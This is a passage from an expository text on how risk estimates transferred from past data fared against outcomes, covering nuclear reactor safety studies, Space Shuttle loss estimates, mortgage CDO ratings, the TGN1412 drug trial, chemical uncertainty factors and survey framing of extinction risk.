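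### The Lewis review

In 1977 the commission asked seven specialists, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the uncertainty band around it was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

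Several of their reasons concern how well old data carry over to new hazards. They asked whether failure rates from non-nuclear plants would hold in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident. In places, Rasmussen's team had also derived a whole distribution from a few data points without accounting for the resulting uncertainty in the final answer.

The team also transferred risk figures within the nuclear industry, analysing only two reactors in detail and extending the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range to reflect the differences between them. One of the two had an automatic pump switch that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors had no such switch in 1975.

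The reviewers were harshest about the treatment of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components together. A boiling-water reactor stops its chain reaction by inserting control rods, and the team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. The chance for a single rod was about one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If one rod failure in every 100 takes all the others with it, they fail together one time in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took the square root of their product:

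√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurdly low, and they saw no reason to assume the true value lay midway between the two limits on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average gives about one in 2 million, 500 times as high as the logarithmic midpoint. The procedure also combined two models' estimates, which differed by a factor of a million, into a single number, so their disagreement did not widen the final band.

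They preferred an estimate from operating experience. During a test, staff at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, implied about six failures in 100,000 demands. That was four to five times the study's figure for the whole shutdown system, a far smaller gap than the dispute over three rods might suggest.

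Other faults in the study pushed the estimate up. Where a number was uncertain, the team often chose the cautious value a regulator would use, and it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis explained that his group accused Rasmussen of greatly understating the uncertainty, but not of overstating or understating the risk. Lewis thought Rasmussen agreed.

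The industry's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst just under four times too low. But it also conceded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. A critic and a defender of the study could therefore disagree about the direction of its error and still agree that its range was too narrow.

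Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, went further than his colleagues and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

### The record of core damage

The commission soon announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, in a statement that WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes. In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Reactor accidents followed at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

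After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, which is 5.4 times the study's central figure and slightly above the top of its band. They expected more than one further accident worldwide within a decade, which follows from this rate, since about 390 reactors accumulate 3,900 reactor-years in that time. No such accident happened in the decade after they wrote, but at their rate the chance of a decade without one was about one in three.

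The comparison depends on what counts as an accident and whose reactors belong in the record. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so Rose and Sweeting had to use lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Some simple counts, with rounded reactor-years, give different answers:

| What the count includes | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
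|---|---|---|---|
| American power reactors to date | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The three well-known accidents worldwide, to 2011 | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same accidents, counting each melted core | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The last two rows differ because three cores melted at Fukushima. Including partial melts in early experimental or prototype reactors would raise the rate further. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design no American utility used, would remove one accident and the operating years of all similar reactors.

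Rasmussen's team made its estimate for American reactors, whose record hardly contradicts it. At a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years is about 22 percent. The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimate, because the same rate gives only a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. At one in 4,000, the top of the stated band, about four accidents would be expected. The central figure was therefore probably several times too low for the world's reactors. The true rate may lie near the top of the band, but there have been too few accidents to tell whether it is inside the band or above it.

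Even this cautious verdict took decades of operation to reach. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study with experience up to that time, concluded that the core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation". It used data from American reactors, reactors worldwide and a third group that added the US Navy's, and an estimate of how experience would grow. But 3,000 reactor-years without an accident would have excluded only rates above one in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the record already included the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had already called the relevance of naval experience questionable. Adding it enlarged the sample but did not show that submarine reactors belonged in the same class as commercial ones.

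### Learning and the largest accidents

Rasmussen's team had warned against multiplying its annual figure by the 1,000 reactors some people expected by 2000, since experience should make later reactors safer. Rose and Sweeting found little or no such learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. With only a few core melts in the data, they would have had trouble detecting anything but a large improvement.

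In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) enlarged the sample by counting less serious accidents and measuring them by cost. In the paper's 2015 preprint, the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1950s onward and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at two or three per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one accident a year worldwide.

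Disasters don't necessarily become rarer when accidents do. Some disasters are "dragon kings", events so extreme that they don't fit the pattern of smaller ones, so extrapolating from small accidents will underestimate their risk. In a separate article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that 388 reactors have a 50% chance of producing an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years.

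The Reactor Safety Study looks worse on this measure than on core melts. The largest property loss it considered was $14 billion, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, put the expected cost of Fukushima at no less than $170 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the study's $14 billion is roughly $60 billion in 2011 dollars, and the two sums cover somewhat different costs. Even so, the rate that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for a larger loss is more than 10,000 times the probability the study gave for a smaller one. The margins beside the study's chart of property damage, a factor of five on probability and a factor of two on cost, are far too small to explain the difference.

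### Common causes and the ranking of accidents

The factor of five doesn't reflect the way one event can cause several failures at once, as it did at Fukushima, where three cores melted. A reactor has several emergency generators so that one can fail without harm, but the tsunami flooded most of the site's generators and electrical equipment together, just as one flood could stop both pumps in the earlier example. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year and the melts were independent, the chance that three particular reactors would all melt in the same year would be one in 8 trillion.

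As with the pumps, accurate records of each generator would not have helped anyone predict the loss of all of them at once. The chance of that depends mostly on where the engineers put the generators and how high the water can rise. At Fukushima, risk figures for separate parts did not carry over to parts that shared a building and a coastline.

Rasmussen's team judged that earthquakes, floods and other external causes added little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, particularly about fires and earthquakes. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had burned through electrical cables and disabled many safety systems at once, though operators managed to keep the core cool. To calculate how close the fire had come to causing a core melt, Rasmussen's team assumed a standard mathematical curve for how long certain valves would keep working and fitted it to a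 single observed time. The reviewers thought this was too little evidence to support the calculation. Much later, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a statistical study of near-accidents, attributed 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the reactor system.

The study was more successful at ranking the accidents it did include. It found that small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a shutdown contributed more to the risk than people had assumed. Until then, public debate had mostly concerned the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not changed its research and inspection priorities to match the findings. The accident at Three Mile Island the following spring involved all three problems the study had identified. A routine loss of feedwater forced a shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and let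 coolant escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

A ranking of accidents can be right even when the absolute figures are wrong. If every component failure rate is three times too low, the estimates for accidents that need one failure are all three times too low, and their order stays the same. The order is less reliable when one accident needs a single failure and another needs four, or when a common cause affects only some of the accidents. Engineers also used the trees to find a plant's weak points. They had corrected the largest single contributor to risk in one reactor type, a check valve problem, by the time of the Lewis review.

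Later assessments filled some of the gaps. NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of five American plants, described dangers that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between safety systems. Analysts had also found new ways for operators to recover a failing reactor, so not every addition raised the estimated risk. The commission advised caution with any estimate of core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 a year, because the method was still so uncertain.

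Reactor manufacturers have since published much lower figures. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors, and that Westinghouse gave a similar figure for its AP1000. The physicist M. V. Ramana calls such figures misleading. Newer designs may well be much safer, but the whole world's experience with power reactors would not have been enough to confirm a rate that low.

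### The Shuttle before its accidents

Although NASA had helped to develop the methods behind the Reactor Safety Study, its managers distrusted them. An early calculation for the Apollo programme put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home below 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do lasting damage and stopped the work. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". The Apollo estimate had been far too pessimistic, and NASA concluded from this that it could do without such estimates.

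The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA assured Americans at the time that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

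The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman noted that on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

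He also described an estimate based on older solid rockets. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 failed, or about one in 25. Many of these failures came early in a rocket's life, before its designers had found their mistakes, so one in 50 seemed more reasonable for a mature design. Very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. A Shuttle has two boosters, so the chance of a booster failure per flight is about double these figures.

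Managers objected that the older rockets had carried no people, and that crewed missions had historically been extremely successful. They too were applying the record of earlier vehicles to the Shuttle, but from a much smaller sample. The United States had flown 31 crewed missions before the Shuttle without losing a crew in flight, which by the zero-event formula rules out only loss rates above about one in ten.

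The Shuttle's early flights also made managers overconfident. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster joints on several flights before Challenger, and managers came to accept the damage because the Shuttle had survived each time. Feynman objected that surviving a fault once doesn't make the fault safe.

### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA lost a second Shuttle, the Columbia, in 2003. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch, and it broke up on re-entry. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk had stayed constant throughout, the estimates would have implied the following numbers of losses:

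| Source of the estimate | Chance per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Solid rockets, two mature boosters | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
| Solid rockets, two boosters with special care | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of two or more losses was about 39 percent under the engineers' figure and about one in a million under the managers'. The record refutes the managers' estimate about as firmly as two accidents could.

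The estimates from earlier rockets came close to the total partly by luck, because two errors partly cancelled. They covered only the boosters, which caused one of the two losses. The record of solid rockets could not have revealed the danger from foam, which caused the other. The rate for mature rockets also looks too high for the boosters alone, which failed once in 135 flights, although NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger and the later flights are weak evidence about the original one.

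After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council told NASA that it relied too heavily on qualitative judgements and should make more use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. NASA's analysts built a full risk model of the Shuttle and kept revising it. As the programme neared its end, they applied the model to earlier flights by removing later design changes and including hazards that nobody had recognised at first.

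The resulting analysis, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, puts the risk at roughly one in ten on the first flights and about one in 100 at the end. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and came down mainly in steps, when the accidents forced NASA to deal with their causes. On these figures, the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was about ten times too low for the flights they had been working on. The analysis is still a calculation made with knowledge of both accidents, but a risk of one in ten fits the early record well enough, since it would have produced no more than one loss in 25 flights about 27 percent of the time.

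The NASA managers' estimate of one in 100,000 has a different fault from the Reactor Safety Study's. The study borrowed component failure rates and gave a range, but the range was too narrow to account for differences between reactors and for parts failing together. The managers had no failure rate from any field that could support their estimate. They relied on the success of earlier crewed flights and on confidence in their own care, and gave a single figure without a range. Even if they had applied the study's factor of five, their upper bound would have been only one in 20,000.

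John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme at the end, defended the early estimates in an interview that collectSPACE reproduces. He said that NASA now understood the real risk, "but there was no way to know at the time". Nobody could have calculated a risk of one in ten with confidence in 1981, but the 31 earlier crewed flights didn't rule it out. The raw failure rate of older solid rockets, doubled because the Shuttle had two boosters, came to about one in 12.

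## Securities, drugs and chemicals: predictions against outcomes

Reactor and Shuttle analysts waited decades to learn how good their estimates were, because their machines had so few accidents. Finance, medicine and toxicology apply old data to new cases much more often. Before 2007, credit rating agencies graded thousands of securities of a kind that had hardly ever defaulted. Drug companies regularly give people compounds that only animals have taken, and regulators decide how much of a chemical people can safely swallow when only rats have been fed it. With so many estimates, mistakes should show up sooner, provided somebody compares the predictions with outcomes. Drug developers and toxicologists do this routinely, but the rating agencies hardly did it for mortgage securities until house prices fell.

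### How company defaults became mortgage ratings

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. The bank that creates it divides this claim into ranked slices, called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the losses until it is worthless, then the next one up, so the top slice is much safer than the average loan. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, divides a pool of other debts in the same way. The first CDOs, in the late 1980s, held company bonds. From 1999, banks increasingly filled them with slices of mortgage-backed securities, many of them middle slices that were hard to sell on their own. A middle slice typically had a BBB rating, close to the lowest that many investors are allowed to buy. Rating agencies nevertheless gave most of a CDO built from such slices their top rating, AAA.

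To rate a CDO, an agency needed the chance that each debt in the pool would default, the share of the money investors would recover if it did, and the correlation between defaults, or how much they tend to happen together. MacKenzie (2011) used documents and 87 interviews to trace where these inputs came from in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*. The agencies had long records for companies. In the early 1990s, Moody's put the ten-year default rate at 1.0 percent for companies with its highest rating and 4.4 percent for those near the bottom of investment grade.

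Mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely to provide reliable default rates, so Standard & Poor's scaled its default rates for companies to fit the little mortgage data it had. Its 2001 model also set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3, partly to keep new ratings consistent with old ones, and used the same figure for two securities backed by the same type of loan. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that consistency with earlier practice influenced the second choice too, but MacKenzie's sources conflict on whether the agency was also able to estimate that figure from data.

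Moody's reached a similar number from its analysts' judgement and past changes in its own ratings. FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, quotes a former Moody's manager, Gary Witt, as saying of such figures that the firm "made them up" by asking analysts how closely they thought the securities were related.

At the time, 0.3 looked cautious, because losses on pairs of American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had an average correlation of only 0.06. An agency that relied on the mortgage record alone would have made a bigger mistake than one that borrowed its figure from companies. The mortgage record was short, and house prices had risen throughout it. The 0.3 figure also mattered less in 2001, when subprime mortgages, those made to borrowers with poor credit, typically made up 30 to 40 percent of such a CDO's pool. By 2004 they often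 made up three quarters or more, so the correlation within one type of loan largely determined the result.

### How correlation sets the risk of the safest slice

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1 or nothing, and each has a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two slices of $1. The lower slice pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the upper one fails only if both do. If *p* is each bond's chance of default and *ρ* the correlation between defaults, then

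P(both default) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the upper slice fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent |
| 0.2 | 2.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent |

(The agencies' 0.3 described the link between the values of the underlying assets, which is a different scale from the one in this table.)

The gap widens quickly as the pool grows. With ten such bonds and a top slice that fails only if all ten default, the chance of failure is one in ten billion at zero correlation and one in ten at perfect correlation. Knowing each bond's default rate exactly wouldn't help an analyst choose between these two figures.

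Repackaging CDO slices into a new CDO makes ratings even more sensitive to errors in the assumed risks. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each with 100 bonds that had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.2. They then pooled the middle slices of all 40 into a second CDO, whose own middle slice earned a AAA rating. When they raised the chance of default to 7.5 percent, the bonds' ratings would have dropped only slightly, but the slice's rating fell to the BBB range. When they instead raised the correlation to 0.6, the slice's rating fell to C, near the bottom of the scale.

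CDOs made of mortgage securities repackaged loans that had already been packaged once. The banks that built the underlying securities had spread the loans across the country, which protected investors against a slump in one city. The main remaining risk was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would affect all the securities, so pooling a hundred of them did little to reduce it. The rating agencies nevertheless treated diversification as reducing risk at both stages. MacKenzie blames this largely on the division of labour inside the agencies, where one team rated the mortgage securities and another fed those ratings into a CDO model as if they were ratings of company bonds.

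Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the securities. They weren't responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and thought their method crude, so they never wrote up the result. According to another interviewee, even a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to build CDOs from middle slices. Witt won approval for a similar check at Moody's, but a contractual dispute kept him from buying the software. The agencies already did this kind of analysis for CDOs built from slices of corporate CDOs, where a single team handled both stages and examined the underlying company debts.

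### Predicted and realised defaults

MacKenzie compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Initial rating | Assumed to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008 percent | 0.10 percent | 12 |
| AA | 0.042 percent | 8.16 percent | 190 |
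| A | 0.088 percent | 29.21 percent | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488 percent | 56.10 percent | 115 |

The table covers the securities that went into CDOs, not the CDOs' own slices. Only one in 1,000 of the top mortgage slices had defaulted outright. Most of the BBB slices failed, and they failed together, which ruined the CDOs built from them. A CDO typically enters an "event of default" when its pool is worth less than the face value of the slices that began with AAA ratings. This happened to about 30 percent of the CDOs of asset-backed securities issued in 2005 and to more than 80 percent of those issued in 2007. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identifies 727 CDOs of this type, worth $641 billion at issue, and estimates that investors would write off $420 billion, or 65 percent.

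An assumed default rate of 0.008 percent, with no range around it, fails the test for inherited false precision. Standard & Poor's raised its default rates when it tested whether a slice deserved AAA, but only to allow for a bad economy. It did not quantify its doubt about whether mortgage securities behave like company bonds. Even a modest allowance for that doubt would have changed the ratings of CDOs made from middle slices, because their margin was so thin. In early 2007 most forecasters expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent of their value, and Cordell and colleagues calculate that a loss of 8 percent would have wiped out the BBB slices.

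Corporate CDOs had no comparable collapse. Rating agencies assessed them with much the same models, but applied those models to the kind of debt that had supplied the data. This is only weak evidence that applying the models to mortgages was at fault, because MacKenzie also attributes the better performance of corporate CDOs partly to a shift in corporate lending towards larger and safer firms.

MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the rating agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the fees. Many people blame greed, since the banks that built the securities also paid for the ratings, and standards do seem to have slipped. Between mid-2005 and mid-2007, the share of a typical subprime security rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth, after adjusting for differences between the loans. MacKenzie considers this small next to errors of up to 300-fold.

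The behaviour of some traders also suggests that they sincerely believed AAA slices were safe. A group at Morgan Stanley expected subprime borrowers to default and bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage slices. To cover the running cost of that bet, the group insured other investors against losses on at least $16 billion of AAA slices of CDOs, whose pools consisted largely of the same kind of BBB slices. The borrowers defaulted as the group expected, but it lost $9 billion on the trade because of the insurance it had sold.

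### From an animal dose to a first human dose

Drug developers also have to estimate a risk before they have any record of it. They give rising doses to animals and find the highest dose that does no significant harm. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so developers convert the dose by body surface area, dividing a monkey's dose per kilogram by about three and a rat's by about six. Under the standard American method, they then divide the result by a safety factor of at least ten, in case people are more sensitive than the conversion implies.

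Companies can check how well animal tests predict harm to people, because most drugs that reach the market have been tested on both. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Harry Olson and colleagues, 2000) pooled 12 companies' records on 150 drugs that had harmed people in trials. Tests on rodents and other animals together had predicted 71 percent of the human harms, while tests on rodents alone had predicted 43 percent. Because the sample included only drugs that had harmed people, the study couldn't measure how often animal tests raise false alarms.

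TGN1412 is the best-known failure of the method. The German company TeGenero developed this antibody to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the T cells that help direct the immune system, and activated them unusually strongly. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly multiplied the T cells that calm an immune reaction. According to *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, the developers tested it on cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because the outer part of their CD28 receptor is identical to the human one. They gave the monkeys 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram, and even the highest dose did no evident harm.

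The standard method converts a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram in monkeys to about 16 in people, then divides by a safety factor of ten to give a starting dose of 1.6. TeGenero more cautiously chose 0.1, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug at about the same time. All six developed a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory proteins. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. They all survived, but according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, several organs stopped working properly in at least four of them, and some were permanently injured.

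### Why a factor of 500 was not enough

British regulators established that the drug was pure and correctly made. Some scientists then suspected that the monkeys' receptor differed from the human one by up to 4 percent, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work confirmed a complete match. The two species' cells responded differently to the drug. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, exposed T cells from both species to it. The human cells produced a long-lasting calcium signal and then large amounts of inflammatory proteins, while the cynomolgus monkey cells didn't produce the signal.

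In 2010 researchers proposed that people and the monkeys reacted differently because of their effector memory T cells, which remain in the tissues after an infection and react fast if it returns. In people these cells carry CD28, but in the monkeys they don't, which nobody knew in 2006. This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which also has to bind to something before the T cells respond.

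The developers had traced the mechanism, as Daniel Steel recommends, but had compared the species at an early step, where the antibody binds, and found a perfect match. Comparing what the T cells did next might have revealed the difference, although tests on human cells in a dish can also be misleading. Standard tests on human blood before the trial had not revealed the danger, because in such tests this antibody has a strong effect only when it is fixed to a surface.

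A larger safety factor would not have solved the problem either. It allows for the possibility that people react to lower doses than monkeys do. But if monkeys' cells lack the receptor, they may tolerate almost any dose, and the highest dose shown to be safe for them depends mainly on where the experimenters stopped. If TeGenero had tested up to 500 milligrams per kilogram without harm, the same calculation would have allowed a starting dose ten times higher.

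An expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations changed how companies run first trials. For high-risk drugs, it advised estimating the lowest dose likely to have *any* effect in people, chiefly from work on human cells, and starting at either that dose or the one from the traditional method, whichever was lower. It also advised giving the drug to one volunteer first and waiting before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency issued guidelines along these lines in 2007.

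A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, spread through the blood plasma, gives a concentration *C* of about 17 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of its receptors at a concentration *K* of about 2, so

share of receptors occupied = *C* / (*C* + *K*) = 17 / (17 + 2) ≈ 90 percent

The cautious starting dose was therefore high enough to produce close to the maximum possible effect. A dose that occupied only 10 percent of the receptors would have been about 75 times lower.

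*Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (Emanuel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 394 early trials that Pfizer had run at three sites. Of 11,028 people who took a study drug, 34 had a serious adverse event and none died. The zero-event formula gives an upper limit on the death rate of about one in 3,700. The trials came from one experienced company, and not all of them tested a drug on people for the first time, so the limit for first trials in general could be higher. In January 2016, a trial in Rennes of a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed one volunteer and put five others in hospital. They had taken repeated doses, after earlier volunteers took smaller amounts without serious trouble. European regulators then extended their guidance to cover the later stages of such trials.

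### Uncertainty factors for chemicals

For pesticides and industrial chemicals, no human trial usually follows the animal tests. Since the 1950s, regulators have commonly set limits by dividing twice by ten:

acceptable daily dose = highest harmless dose in animals / (10 × 10)

If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, regulators set the limit for people at 0.5. They divide by ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by ten again in case some people are more sensitive than average. Regulators call these divisors uncertainty factors, and may add more when, for example, nobody has run a long-term study.

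The factors explicitly allow for transfer uncertainty, and the lognormal distribution from the hierarchical model gives a rough estimate of the share of chemicals they cover. Suppose each factor of ten is large enough for 95 percent of chemicals, and the two differences vary independently around a median of one. Each difference then has a *σ* of ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.4, and their combined *σ* is 1.4 × √2, or about 1.98. A combined factor of 26 would cover 95 percent of chemicals, and the full factor of 100 covers about 99 percent, because the two differences are seldom both large for the same chemical.

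The remaining one percent may contain the chemicals that matter most. Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960 but causes almost none in rats. Dividing a harmless rat dose by 100 would not have protected those babies, for much the same reason the factor of 500 failed with TGN1412.

This procedure gives a regulator a cautious limit, not an estimate of the risk. Someone who read the limit of 0.5 as the dose at which harm begins would usually overstate the danger. The procedure deliberately errs on the side of caution, and people lose out when that keeps a useful product off the market.

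### Read-across and its error rate

Many chemicals have no animal data. For these, a toxicologist can use read-across, which predicts the toxicity of an untested chemical from tested ones with a similar structure. This is a choice of reference class, and it depends on similar molecules behaving alike in the body, which they don't always do. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can blind people, and ethanol into the acid in vinegar.

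In a 2018 paper, *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data*, Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University measured how often read-across goes wrong, using safety files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency. They hid the known result for some chemicals, predicted it from the chemicals' nearest neighbours, and compared the two. Simple read-across achieved a balanced accuracy of 70 to 80 percent across nine types of harm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful chemicals that the method flags and the share of harmless ones that it clears. A more elaborate version, which also used data on other properties of the chemicals, reached 80 to 95 percent.

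They compared this with the repeatability of the animal tests themselves. Laboratories that repeated a standard test on the same chemical got the same result 78 to 96 percent of the time. The two measures are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the computer is more reliable than the animal tests, but no prediction of an animal test result can be much more reliable than the result itself.

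A regulator can use an error rate like this to work out how far to trust a prediction. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 chemicals are harmful and the method classifies 75 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 75 of the harmful chemicals and 225 of the harmless ones, so three quarters of its alarms are false. It clears the other 700, of which 25, or about one in 28, are harmful. The method would work quite well for choosing which chemicals to test first, but badly as the only check on something people will eat.

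### What makes a transfer checkable

The toxicologists could measure their error because they knew both the prediction and the result for thousands of chemicals. Each pair gives the error of one transfer, and the spread of these errors estimates the transfer uncertainty, *t*. Drug companies have fewer pairs, but 150 drugs were enough to show that animal tests miss a substantial share of human harms.

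The rating agencies seemed to have plenty of pairs too, with thousands of mortgage securities and years of payments. But nearly all of these securities depended on the same national housing market, so they amounted to little more than a single case for estimating the effect of a nationwide fall in prices, and no such fall had happened yet. In the agencies' own data on companies, 6.1 percent of those rated Ba, just below investment grade, defaulted in the ten years from 1974, and 21.2 percent in the ten years from 1981. If the default rate for one grade of company debt could more than triple between two periods, a single calm period for mortgages was a poor basis for a figure like 0.008 percent.

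When few predictions can be matched with outcomes, knowledge of the mechanism helps because it can show that a new case doesn't belong with the old ones. The specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 didn't need a record of mortgage crashes. They traced the payments from the borrowers up to the CDO and saw that the same losses would hit many slices at once. For TGN1412, the relevant fact about monkey T cells was unknown, but the drug was meant to override a normal control on the immune system, which was reason enough to doubt a rule that had worked for ordinary drugs.

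Feedback is most useful when it comes early, before a mistake does much damage. Investors who bought BBB mortgage slices used to provide some of it. Many had their own default models, and as late as 2003 a buyer might have a week to study the individual loans and demand changes to the pool. By 2005–06 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of these slices. CDO managers earned fees for completing deals and had to buy something, so the loans got much less scrutiny just as lending standards fell. By the time the mistake became visible, investors had bought $641 billion of the CDOs. The TGN1412 trial, by contrast, stopped after the drug injured six people in one day, and it would probably have injured only one if the first man had received the drug alone.

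Even when a transfer has been well checked, its measured error rate applies only to cases like those in the check. Luechtefeld and colleagues' figures for simple read-across come from chemicals that are similar enough to tested ones, so the figures don't apply to a molecule with no such neighbour. Decades of experience with ordinary drugs gave developers good grounds for trusting a safety factor of ten, but very few of those drugs were antibodies designed to switch on the immune system.

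## Experiments on how familiar risks change estimates of unfamiliar ones

Toxicologists can check their predictions against thousands of test results, but no such data exist for human extinction, so researchers who want a probability for it have to ask people. People with no record to go on may judge the scale of the risk by comparing it with risks whose frequencies are known, and the researcher may supply some of these in the question. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how much such details of a question change the answer.

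In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes. Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The graduates' median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI by then. Both figures were close to the experts' and about five times the superforecasters'.

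In a follow-up, the institute asked respondents from the same sample the question in a different way. It first showed them ten events with known or calculable probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Respondents then stated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

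| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" after ten examples | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5 percent, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2 percent, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government could justify enormous spending based on the first figure but almost none based on the second.

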